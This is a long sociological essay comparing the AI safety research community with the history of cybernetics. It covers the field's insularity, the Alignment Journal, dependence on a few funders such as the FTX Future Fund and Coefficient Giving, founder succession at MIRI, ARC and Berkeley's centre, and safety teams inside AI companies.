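In a 2024 study of how the field's ideas spread, Ahmed and colleagues see the forums as one part of a system whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted to the forums. Of the four mechanisms they describe, community-building brings people in through forums and career advice,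 while the other three, forecasts, papers and prizes, produce the community's claims about AI. New members also do research, which attracts more members.

They also write that the spread of members through technology companies, universities and policy organisations gives the community a continuing voice in debates about AI. A similar scattering was part of the decline of cybernetics. The difference may be that the imaginary student keeps reading the same forums after taking a company job. The cyberneticians had such a shared forum for only three years.

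### Insularity and speed

People who train, fund and review one another risk sharing the same mistakes. This is the main criticism in Transformer's article on AI safety's insularity. It describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, in which colleagues, funders, friends and partners are often the same people. Transformer is itself close to this circle, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

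Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers, whereas someone he already knows is "so much easier". Macy members probably thought the same about their guests. Choosing this way isn't improper, but if most people do it, people in a field hear mainly from those they already know.

The article's clearest example of intellectual harm comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers by examining its internal parts. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the mainstream venues and so rediscover existing methods. The Santa Fe researchers who reinvented parts of cybernetics could not have learned it in a university programme, whereas the older work on language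 processing is available and, if the complaint is right, the newcomers aren't reading it.

It is hard to know how often this happens. The article gives good evidence that the community is socially close, but only a few examples of that closeness leading to bad or repeated research.

Researchers who avoid academic publishing usually say it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". The AAAI timetable is consistent with his figure. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, added that people have usually seen the important papers on social media before the conference. Peer review in computer science is also unpaid and tedious, and some reviewers now hand it to ChatGPT.

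This explains why researchers share their work before it is reviewed, but not why they would never seek a review, since a machine-learning researcher can post a paper online the day it is finished and submit it to a conference the same week. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported other motives in a 2023 LessWrong post. When he asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last reason concerns time, and the first is close to an admission of insularity. Far more safety papers appear at research conferences now, so these reasons probably apply to fewer people than they did then.

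### The society's lost journal

The history of cybernetics also shows that a society can lose its journal. In the early 1970s the officers of the American Society for Cybernetics quarrelled with the publisher of the society's *Journal of Cybernetics* and took the dispute to arbitration. The publisher won, and the journal carried on without the society, printing mostly engineering papers.

The society lost control of its journal at about the time its members most needed somewhere to publish new work. Cyberneticians were turning towards biology and the social sciences, and von Foerster introduced the term "second-order cybernetics" at the society's 1974 meeting. The society re-established a connection with its former journal in the early 1980s, by which time the title had become *Cybernetics and Systems*. A journal named after the field had existed throughout, but this did little to help the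 people trying to keep the field together.

### The Alignment Journal

In 2026, eight years after the Alignment Forum's founders chose a forum over a journal, researchers from the same community started the Alignment Journal. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, first described it in March in *An alignment journal coming soon*. Replying in part to the 2018 argument for a forum, they agree that forums are fast but think the feedback is uneven, seldom includes a thorough expert review of less popular work, and earns reviewers no academic credit. They also think that existing journals are slow and often lack expertise in the problems, and that machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term performance gains.

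The journal's most unusual feature is that it pays reviewers. In early plans, the editors suggested paying $500 to $2,000 per review, with an average of about $3,000 per paper. One proposed scale started at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled that sum for an excellent review, and added $100 for each week the reviewer beat a four-week deadline. A reviewer who finished an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600.

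Each accepted paper will also carry a summary by one of its reviewers, explaining the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. In the original plan, the reviewer who writes the summary receives a bonus, and the authors can object to the wording and withdraw the paper if the disagreement isn't resolved. Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper, but the journal normally publishes their names once it is accepted.

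The organisers had tried both ideas on a smaller scale for the proceedings of the 2025 ILIAD conference, where payments were set to average about $850 a paper. They had worried that reviewers and authors would fight over the summaries, but found very little conflict.

The editors foresee several problems with paying reviewers. Outsiders might see it as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and editors might favour reviewers they know. Some suitable people can't accept the money, including most staff of government bodies such as the AI Security Institute. The editors plan to let reviewers donate their fee to charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

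The journal's rules address the complaint about speed fairly well. Authors must post a preprint before they submit, so readers don't have to wait for the reviews. The editors hope to eventually cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. To bring in strangers as reviewers, the journal lists manuscripts publicly and lets any researcher volunteer to review one. Editors will also normally invite no more than one reviewer the author suggested.

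Several of the eight senior editors, who have the final say on scholarly decisions, hold university posts, including professorships at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and University College London. Others come from independent alignment groups. The seven advisers include Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who both spoke at the London workshop. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, and it means the journal can only partly avoid the insularity its editors want to reduce. One reader of the March announcement thought it seemed aimed at LessWrong rather than at researchers in general. An organiser replied that "it's just how we tend to talk" and promised more conventional wording.

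The journal's scope is narrow: a paper must contribute something that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, a formal framework or a precise conceptual argument. The editors welcome experiments that test such contributions, and rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems. They will reject new benchmarks, tests of models' abilities that offer no theoretical advance, and most reports of findings about the internals of a particular network. For now they are also unlikely to consider work on governance or on AI's effects on society. This scope gives the journal a clear identity, but much AI safety research, including a good part of the London programme, would have to be published elsewhere.

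The journal belongs to a nonprofit, Principles of Intelligence, and its own staff build the software, so no outside publisher is in a position to take the title, as one did from the cyberneticians. The editors expect to make the journal independent later, and they have promised that accepted papers will stay online even if it closes. Its funding is less secure than its ownership, since charitable funds are paying for the first year and the editors still need a broader group of donors.

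*The Alignment Journal* accepted submissions only from invited authors for some months, until MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) opened it to everyone on 22 October 2026. That day, its homepage showed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. The four manuscripts needed nine reviewers in total but had only three, and two of the manuscripts had none. An alignment researcher who needs a recognised publication this year will still have to send the work to another field's conference or journal.

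## Dependence on a few funders

Many new institutions, like the Alignment Journal, start on short-term charitable money, and how long they last depends partly on what their donors will pay for. A grant for a meeting is soon spent, but the people who attend usually have salaries elsewhere. When the Macy Foundation stopped funding the cybernetics conferences in 1953, the core members still had their university posts. A project grant pays for staff and equipment, usually for a few years, after which the staff need another grant. A studentship supports someone through a doctorate, which produces a possible successor if there is a job for them. An endowed post lasts longest. If a donor gives a university $4 million and it spends 4 per cent a year, it has $160,000 annually for a professor and can appoint another when the first retires.

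### How the BCL paid its way

The BCL depended almost entirely on project money. Von Foerster prepared for the laboratory by spending a sabbatical studying the nervous system with McCulloch and physiology with Rosenblueth (Albert Müller, *A Brief History of the BCL*, 2000). The BCL opened on 1 January 1958, the day its first contract, from the Office of Naval Research, began.

The military asked for little in return. The Air Force and the Navy had enormous budgets for basic research in the 1950s and 1960s, and by Müller's account the BCL never supplied a product they used or valued. Its staff built the Numarete, a machine that determined how many objects were in front of it by passing signals from light sensors through a network of simple artificial neurons. They also studied white blood cells and forecast world population growth. The German philosopher Gotthard Günther worked there on a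 new kind of logic. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana first set out autopoiesis, his theory of how living things continually produce themselves, in a BCL report.

Müller lists 25 grants and contracts between 1958 and 1974. Sorting them by sponsor shows how heavily the laboratory relied on one office of the Air Force.

| Sponsor | Grants and contracts |
|---|---|
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | 11 |
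| Other parts of the Air Force | 4 |
| Navy and Army | 2 |
| Civilian federal agencies | 6 |
| Private foundations | 2 |

The list gives no sums, and several entries renew earlier grants, so the count is only a rough guide.

This money paid the students who worked at the BCL and even the secretary, as Müller explains in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*. The department of electrical engineering, to which the BCL belonged, covered only a fraction of the costs. According to Müller, Günther had a permanent professorship from 1967 but had to move more and more of his work to Germany when his research grant ran out in 1970.

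### The Mansfield Amendment

The amendment is section 203 of the US *Public Law 91-121*, which authorised defence spending for the year to June 1970 and became law on 19 November 1969. It barred the use of that money for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Umpleby's *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* describes the amendment as an attempt to calm the universities, where students were protesting against the Vietnam War and military research on campus. Yet it restricted basic research rather than work on weapons. Von Foerster said that the BCL's research on cognition had no military application, which by Umpleby's account made it ineligible for Pentagon support.

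The BCL had begun to lose grants before the amendment became law. Müller's list shows seven running in the middle of 1968 and only three when the amendment became law. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research also gave the BCL another grant afterwards, which ran from October 1970 to September 1972. The amendment covered only one year's funding, and the following year Congress softened the wording so that a project needed only a potential military use in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

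Defence research was also losing money for other reasons. Donald MacArthur, a Pentagon official, told Physics Today that the Act would take away less than the 13 to 15 per cent cut that basic and applied research already faced in fiscal year 1970. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, objected that the Air Force office funded some research not closely related to the Air Force's mission, leaving less money for research that was. After the amendment passed, the Air Force reviewed all the office's current projects. Senator Mike Mansfield followed up by requesting the GAO review published as *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*.

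For the BCL, the loss of two officials may have done more damage than the wording of the law. Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson were the leading officers of the Air Force office's information sciences directorate, which had paid for unusual research at several universities. Swanson was planning a centre for cognitive science at the University of Georgia that would include the BCL group, but the Air Force removed her and Wooster and closed the directorate. Ernst von Glasersfeld, who held one of their contracts at Georgia, recalled being offered a renewal with more money and at least one extra post. Instead, he learned by telegram on 6 January 1970 that the money had stopped in December, and he and three other employees had no idea what to do.

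Von Glasersfeld thought the officials were removed mainly because they were civilians in a military office. If so, the BCL might have lost its best supporters even without the amendment. The three changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed, but Müller considers the directorate's closure the immediate cause of the crisis.

### The closure

In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to Günther that he was in Washington almost every second week, looking for an office to take over the projects. Old doors were being walled up, he wrote, and new ones stayed open only briefly. He and his colleagues were working past midnight on proposals and reports, and he was trying to get as many students as possible through their doctorates and into jobs before the next year.

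Müller's appendix of proposals gives the sums von Foerster's group requested. Comparing it with the list of sponsors shows which requests probably succeeded.

| Date of proposal | Funder | Sum requested | Matching grant in Müller's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | US Office of Education | $139,000 for one year | None |
| August 1970 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | $69,875 for the first of two years | October 1970 to September 1972 |
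| February 1972 | National Science Foundation | $917,841 over four years | None |
| June 1972 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | $99,906 | None |
| June 1973 | POINT, a private foundation in San Francisco | $16,000 | September 1973 to August 1974 |

Von Foerster's group sent its largest funding request to a new National Science Foundation programme, Research Applied to National Needs, which it hoped would replace the Pentagon as a funder. The group wanted to build a system that the public could question in ordinary language from terminals in everyday places. The system would reply with an answer or with another question that led towards one. The proposal reminds Müller of early non-commercial ideas for the internet.

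Reviewers judged the group's proposals by the standards of their own disciplines. A specialist in perception thought the planned machines could not cope with the range of human cognition. A computer expert wanted a different programming language, and a third reviewer, apparently a social scientist, doubted the social benefit. Another, who seemed to know the AI work at MIT, found the plan "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". Some of these objections may have been right, since the planned system was far beyond the computers of 1972. But the BCL had no established body of reviewers from its own field to turn to.

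By August 1972 the laboratory had one secretary, whose salary von Foerster paid himself, and he had to wait until he could afford to make Günther a copy of the latest proposal. In May 1973 the last remaining government office turned him down. He told his wife, Mai, that he had no wish to teach introductory electrical engineering at his age. In the summer of 1974 he announced his retirement to the head of the department, who, he reported, gave an audible sigh of relief. Twelve graduate students still needed supervision, and the laboratory took another two years to wind down. This probably explains why Umpleby dates the retirement to 1976.

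Von Foerster therefore retired mainly because of the loss of funding. Open Humanities Press' *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013) describes the retirement as unwanted, and Mai von Foerster wrote in 1975 that her husband suffered phantom pains for the laboratory, like an amputee. Had the funding continued, he could have stayed several more years and perhaps trained a successor.

Müller goes further and concludes that the decline was due only to a lack of funding, but his own evidence suggests that this is too strong. The BCL had little support at its university. Parents had protested about the obscenity and drug references in a publication from one of von Foerster's courses, and he had to defend himself at a hearing. The laboratory also depended on von Foerster intellectually. Maturana couldn't remember anything one would call a BCL meeting. Von Foerster talked to each group separately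 and could understand them all, but the groups could not always understand one another. With more money, the BCL would have lasted longer, but it would still have had trouble replacing him.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety lost funding much faster in November 2022. The philanthropic FTX Future Fund had launched that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, in its first year to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on humanity's long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million.

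In early November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them all. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it probably could not honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

The $160 million is an upper limit on the committed money that AI safety could have lost, because part of it was for other causes and some grantees had already been paid. Grantees who had been paid could still lose the money, because those managing a bankrupt company's affairs can try to recover money for its creditors, including money it gave to charity. Effective Ventures, which then housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed to pay back almost $27 million.

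Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited applications from grantees who had lost money, which gave it more applicants than before. But it also paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it considered whether to become more selective.

### Comparing the two losses

The BCL and the FTX grantees lost their funding for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research. The BCL's grants ran out one by one over several years, which gave von Foerster time to place students in jobs and write new proposals. FTX's grantees had only a few days, and some had already hired people or signed leases because they had been promised money. The BCL closed despite the longer warning, while AI safety as a whole had more than twice as many workers in 2025 as in 2022, even allowing for errors in the estimates. That growth doesn't show that every grantee recovered.

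Much of the difference probably comes from which other funders were available. Von Foerster's other possible funders were agencies that did not know his subject and whose reviewers came from other fields. FTX's grantees could apply to a larger funder whose staff had followed AI safety for years and wanted it to continue. AI safety was also spread over dozens of organisations, many of which had never depended on FTX, whereas the BCL was the leading American centre of its field.

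The collapse of the FTX Future Fund was a fairly mild test for AI safety, because the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, survived. If Open Philanthropy had failed instead, the Future Fund, a new organisation with a small staff, would have had to judge hundreds of requests for help. The rescue also made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, at least for a time.

### Today's donors

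Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 towards groups working on "navigating transformative AI", meaning AI that could change society on a very large scale. The article appeared soon after the grantmaker took its new name in late 2025, so the sum covers about two years, or roughly $100 million a year. Recipients include nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. At $200,000 a year per full-time worker, including overheads, this would pay for some 500 people, close to half the usual estimate of the field's size. The actual number is probably smaller, because grants also pay for computing and events.

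The $205 million is one funder's spending, and how much the field relies on that funder also depends on what everyone else gives. Transformer describes a tight circle of donors linked to effective altruism, who also fund much of the training of new researchers, including MATS and a similar programme called ARENA. Some organisations they support have hired the funders' staff. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, has recruited people from Coefficient Giving and from Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker in the circle.

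The other large donors are less independent of one another than they appear, because they share financial ties to the AI company Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune is behind Coefficient Giving, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic's own founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, most of which is presumably in the company's shares.

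The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, is potentially the richest funder. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent and announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and on helping society withstand the effects of AI. Those plans cover much more than AI safety research, so the $25 billion is a poor guide to how much the field will receive.

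The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors. This protects grantees if one donor leaves, but less so if the donors all made their money in the same industry.

Having several funders still helps, because an applicant rejected by one can try another whose staff may disagree. But if the market value of AI companies fell sharply, several of these donors would have less to give at once. Coefficient Giving may be less exposed than the others because most of the fortune behind it came from Facebook, although Facebook's owner, Meta, is now a large AI developer. The danger from AI would not necessarily fall with share prices, and researchers who lost their grants would also find fewer jobs at AI companies. Donors who hold shares in an AI company might also hesitate to support work that would slow it down.

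### With and without the largest funder

The Alignment Journal is a new institution with several supporters, but it relies on one of them. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund, provided the journal's first year of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added a supplement, and NTT Research, part of a Japanese telecommunications group, donated goods or services. The announcement doesn't include the amounts. Without the Tactical Opportunities Fund, the journal would have lacked its main support for paying reviewers and staff.

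How soon an organisation must cut back after losing a funder depends on its savings and the funder's share of its income. Suppose a nonprofit spends $3 million a year and gets $1.8 million of that from one funder. If that funder leaves, the nonprofit falls short by $150,000 a month. With $900,000 in the bank, it has six months to replace the money or reduce its staff. Two funders giving $900,000 each would leave it safer, unless both withdrew at the same time.

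### Should so few people decide?

The BCL's history offers a good argument for concentrated funding. For most of a decade, Wooster and Swanson's office supported a philosopher's work on logic and a laboratory that made no military products. Reviewers from ordinary disciplines later turned down the BCL's proposals, and similar reviewers might have done the same in 1962. A few officials who believed in the work could keep funding it, even though a committee would have found it strange.

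AI safety has benefited in a similar way. Transformer notes that federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, and that effective altruists took it seriously early, when many academics considered it a fringe subject. A donor who already understands the subject can also decide quickly. By contrast, von Foerster spent months on proposals of more than a hundred pages, and most of those he wrote after 1970 won no funding.

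The same freedom lets a funder's tastes shape a whole field. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. He may be wrong about the research, which has attracted many academics for their own reasons. But a young researcher who shares his doubts has few other places to apply, and may choose interpretability simply because it has funding.

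Generous outside money can also discourage an institution from building local support. Müller argues that the BCL could be eccentric because it hardly needed the university, and that this independence led to its closure when the outside money stopped. AI safety nonprofits that work apart from universities are in a similar position, since no department has promised to keep their staff if a grant ends.

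A large funder could reduce this danger by endowing posts or giving organisations several years of reserves, so that people would still be paid if the funder collapsed or lost interest. But the money would be harder to move if the research turned out to be mistaken. Donors who expect very powerful AI within a few years also have little reason to pay for a professor in 2050.

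## Founders and what happens when they leave

An endowed chair can outlive its first holder, but new fields usually begin with people nobody appointed. A founder sets a field's agenda by deciding which problems matter and how to work on them. Founders also attract recruits, reassure donors and get a hearing from outsiders who would ignore an unknown researcher.

What a field loses depends on how its founder leaves. After a founder dies, people still read the books, but donors who trusted the author may gradually stop giving. Retirement is less disruptive because the founder can keep advising. After a quarrel, both sides remain active, and their followers may have to choose between them. Founders who change their minds may take their reputation and donors to a new cause, leaving behind the people they recruited to the old one.

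Cybernetics suffered as its leaders died, retired and quarrelled. Von Neumann died in 1957, Wiener in 1964 and McCulloch in 1969, and von Foerster retired after the BCL's money ran out. Long before his death, Wiener, the field's most famous author, had broken with McCulloch, its main organiser, a rift that Umpleby mentions. Wiener had also stopped attending the conferences McCulloch chaired.

### A split in the cybernetics society

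The American Society for Cybernetics (ASC) recovered from its quarrel of the late 1970s by reuniting with its Philadelphia rival, the American Cybernetics Association. Umpleby credits the reunion to Barry Clemson, Doreen Steg, Klaus Krippendorff and others. The reunited society kept the ASC's name and adopted its rival's by-laws, which looks like a sensible compromise.

Von Foerster had moved to California by then, and former students did much of the repair work. Krippendorff and Umpleby had both trained at the BCL, so cybernetics had successors, but neither man had a department of cybernetics in which to train the next generation. Krippendorff taught communication at the University of Pennsylvania, and Umpleby taught management at George Washington University.

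### Yudkowsky's institute changes course

Eliezer Yudkowsky started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided he had been completely wrong. Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, describes this and later changes of direction in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

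| Period | MIRI's main effort |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem, which MIRI first called "Friendly AI" |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with human survival and better reasoning |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and decide |
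| 2017 to 2020 | New alignment projects that needed more engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a more promising plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

MIRI made the latest change during 2023 and announced it in January 2024. By then its leaders had little hope for their own research. In December 2020, Nate Soares, who ran the institute at the time, had written that the projects begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI's leaders also doubted that anyone else would solve alignment in time.

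Meanwhile the public had taken their warnings better than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was. MIRI decided to press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought such efforts very unlikely to succeed, but he knew of no plan with better odds.

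MIRI has changed managers several times, but its founder, Yudkowsky, has never left, though he has not managed the institute himself for many years. Michael Vassar was its president around 2010, Luke Muehlhauser was executive director until 2015, and Soares followed him. In October 2023 Bourgon took over from Soares, who became president, while Yudkowsky became chair of the board. MIRI said Bourgon had already been handling much of the daily work.

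Whether MIRI kept its purpose depends on how broadly one defines that purpose. Bourgon says MIRI has always worked for a good long-term future and should drop any strategy that turns out to be wrong. That is a reasonable way to run a charity, but it offers little security to someone hired to carry out the old strategy. In a footnote to the update, one dissenter argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards. A reader commented that MIRI would probably gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical research.

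The staff changed along with the work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) introduced two senior recruits, Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications. Neither appears on MIRI's 2026 staff list, *Team*. Of the 21 people listed below the leadership, ten work in communications, writing or media, and four are technical governance researchers, who study questions such as how to verify an international agreement. Only four others have research titles. MIRI still supports a little technical alignment research of its own.

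Donors may be slower to change direction. In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, hoping for $6 million, and said it didn't know how many past funders would support the new work. MIRI (2025) later reported raising just over $1.8 million and securing all of a $1.6 million matching grant, for a total of at most about $3.4 million. The result was disappointing but not an emergency, since MIRI had expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve even without new donations, enough for 15 months at its projected spending of $8 million a year.

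Yudkowsky remains important to MIRI's public standing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. But Soares shares the interviews with him, and Soares, Bourgon and the governance researchers have held most of the meetings with policymakers. In August 2026 Soares told Exame (*'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, 2026) that the United States and China should monitor advanced chips as they do fissile material. MIRI could probably continue this campaign without its founder, though it would lose much of its publicity.

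The campaign is also moving further from research. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* introduced a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope of reaching people who haven't yet thought about the larger danger. MIRI has since published policy memos, including a collection of Chinese government statements on cooperation over AI.

### Christiano's centre and its offshoot

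Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to explain what neural networks do.

ARC also had a project called ARC Evals to test the abilities of advanced models. In late 2023 the project became a separate nonprofit, now METR. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* names Beth Barnes as its leader at the separation. Christiano served as a technical adviser and board member, but METR's *Paul Christiano* lists him as no longer affiliated.

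METR kept its original purpose, testing models, without him. This is good evidence that a project can do well after leaving the organisation that started it, but weaker evidence about succession, because Barnes was already running the work. She became METR's own founder, so it will face the usual succession problem if she leaves.

ARC provides a better test, because Christiano went to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Hilton, a mathematician who had also worked at OpenAI, became ARC's executive director, and MATS's *Jacob Hilton* lists him in that post. ARC continued its theoretical work, and one of its researchers wrote on its blog that in 2025 it was making conceptual progress faster than at any time since the researcher's first internship there in 2022. An insider's impression is weak evidence of good results,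 but it doesn't suggest that ARC was falling apart.

By autumn 2026 Christiano was back as executive director of ARC, which lists him and Hilton among its five full-time researchers. ARC had survived his absence and kept its purpose, although a group of five can change a great deal when one person comes or goes. Because Christiano returned, Hilton's period in charge doesn't show whether ARC could manage without its founder permanently.

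According to his website, Christiano still advises the government centre, and the OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board and its safety committee. To avoid a conflict of interest, he has withdrawn from all the centre's model evaluations and all its work involving OpenAI. Evaluating models was a large part of his earlier work there, so the centre has lost some of his help while OpenAI has gained an experienced overseer. A small field that relies on the same few people in several places can lose some of their help even when nobody dies, retires or quarrels.

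### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Stuart Russell was a well-known computer scientist long before he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. His standing helped bring alignment to machine-learning researchers who had paid little attention to MIRI. Russell was still directing the centre in 2025, so its history can't show how well it would keep its purpose or staff without him.

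The centre has some protection that ARC lacks. Its students earn Berkeley doctorates, which remain useful whatever happens to the centre, and some already have groups elsewhere that would still exist if it closed. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both had Russell as a doctoral adviser. The BCL's graduates also found university posts, but Hadfield-Menell can train students in alignment itself.

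A university does not have to replace a founder with someone who shares the founder's interests. When Russell retires, Berkeley could hire an expert in robotics or computer vision, and the centre's remaining members would then have to find another senior professor to lead it.

### Several founders or one

AI safety does not depend on a single founder as the BCL depended on von Foerster. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the race to build smarter-than-human AI, and Christiano is trying to explain neural networks well enough to detect and correct dangerous behaviour. Russell has argued for machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. When MIRI lost hope in its technical research, ARC and the Berkeley centre could carry on with theirs. The field also survived the 2024 closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded.

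But having several founders didn't save cybernetics. Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Bateson and Mead each had a discipline to return to, and parts of the subject went with them. Rival founders protect a field only if people who leave one can work for another and stay in the field.

In AI safety they often can. MIRI helped set up an office for other organisations, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does more experimental work. It also sends Redwood applicants who don't fit MIRI's narrower research. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood and once worked at MIRI, now sits on ARC's board.

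Researchers whose speciality has only one main backer are in a worse position. MIRI largely created agent foundations, and when it turned to policy, several people working on the subject had to look for support elsewhere. Someone involved in the search complained in a comment under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the subject still had no new home. A network called AFFINE had applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, and it still looked as though they would have to apply individually. The ILIAD conferences and the Alignment Journal now give such theorists places to meet and publish, but neither can replace a salary. AI safety as a whole may therefore survive the loss of a founder even as one of its specialities disperses.

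### Was the field built on charisma?

People sometimes describe AI safety as a movement built around charismatic founders. The sociologist Max Weber called authority "charismatic" when it rests on a leader's gifts that seem exceptional. He thought such authority was unstable because followers must eventually find a successor or replace personal loyalty with rules and formal positions. If loyalty to Yudkowsky held AI safety together, his departure could badly damage it.

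There is some evidence of Yudkowsky's personal influence. Transformer reports that many of the field's most prominent researchers say his writings helped them decide to join it. Those writings include his essays on the dangers of AI and a long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. But an essay can persuade readers without making them loyal to its author. Christiano and Russell have gone on to pursue research that Yudkowsky thinks is unlikely to succeed.

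As MIRI's president, Vassar rejected the idea that its staff were followers. In *Looking into the Future*, Greater Kashmir's extract from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he calls them "the opposite of joiners" and says they usually recognise the danger before they hear of MIRI. His own history fits this only partly, since he had read Yudkowsky online for years and was thinking of working on the dangers of nanotechnology until the two met in 2003. Barrat found Yudkowsky reclusive, sparing with his time and secretive about where he lived.

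"Charismatic", then, describes Yudkowsky's writing better than his leadership. That makes the field less fragile, since people can keep reading him whether or not he is still at MIRI. His charisma on the page may also have kept some people away. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics used to view the alignment community with the suspicion they might feel towards a religious recruiter.

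Newcomers now have many other ways into the field. Saphra says universities have plenty of students interested in AI safety. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. No founder could have personally interviewed all these people, let alone inspired them.

The numbers support the view that AI safety can recruit without its founders, but they don't show why people apply. Some applicants may have read Yudkowsky as teenagers, some may have become worried after using ChatGPT, and some may just want a job at an AI company. People who came for the jobs won't leave because a founder does, but they may also have less reason to stay when another part of machine learning offers better work.

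## Safety teams inside AI companies

Many newcomers to AI safety hope to work for the companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all pay people to work on AI safety under that name. Early cybernetics had no comparable employers. Engineers used feedback every day, but hardly anyone apart from a few laboratories such as the BCL paid people to be cyberneticians.

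### What a company offers

Companies pay far better than universities. Transformer puts the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Companies also have the equipment to train leading models, which in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars per model. Developers keep their best models closed, so anyone who wants to study one during its training usually has to work for its developer, although some employees report having little more access than academics.

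Employees can also reach the people who make the decisions. In the summer of 2026 Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was worried about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps that researchers read to check what a model is doing. He posted a proposal against such designs in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and says he discussed a later version with a board member. The account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A professor could have published the same argument, but would have had much more trouble getting an answer.

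None of the companies seems to publish a current headcount for its safety staff. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column, gives her count as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. The count doesn't define a safety role, which could mean alignment research, policy work or handling product abuse. The 2025 estimate of the field's size gave OpenAI only 15 technical full-time equivalents, and recruitment alone can't explain such a large difference. If Olson's proportions are roughly right, OpenAI has more than half of these jobs.

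### Publishing and job security

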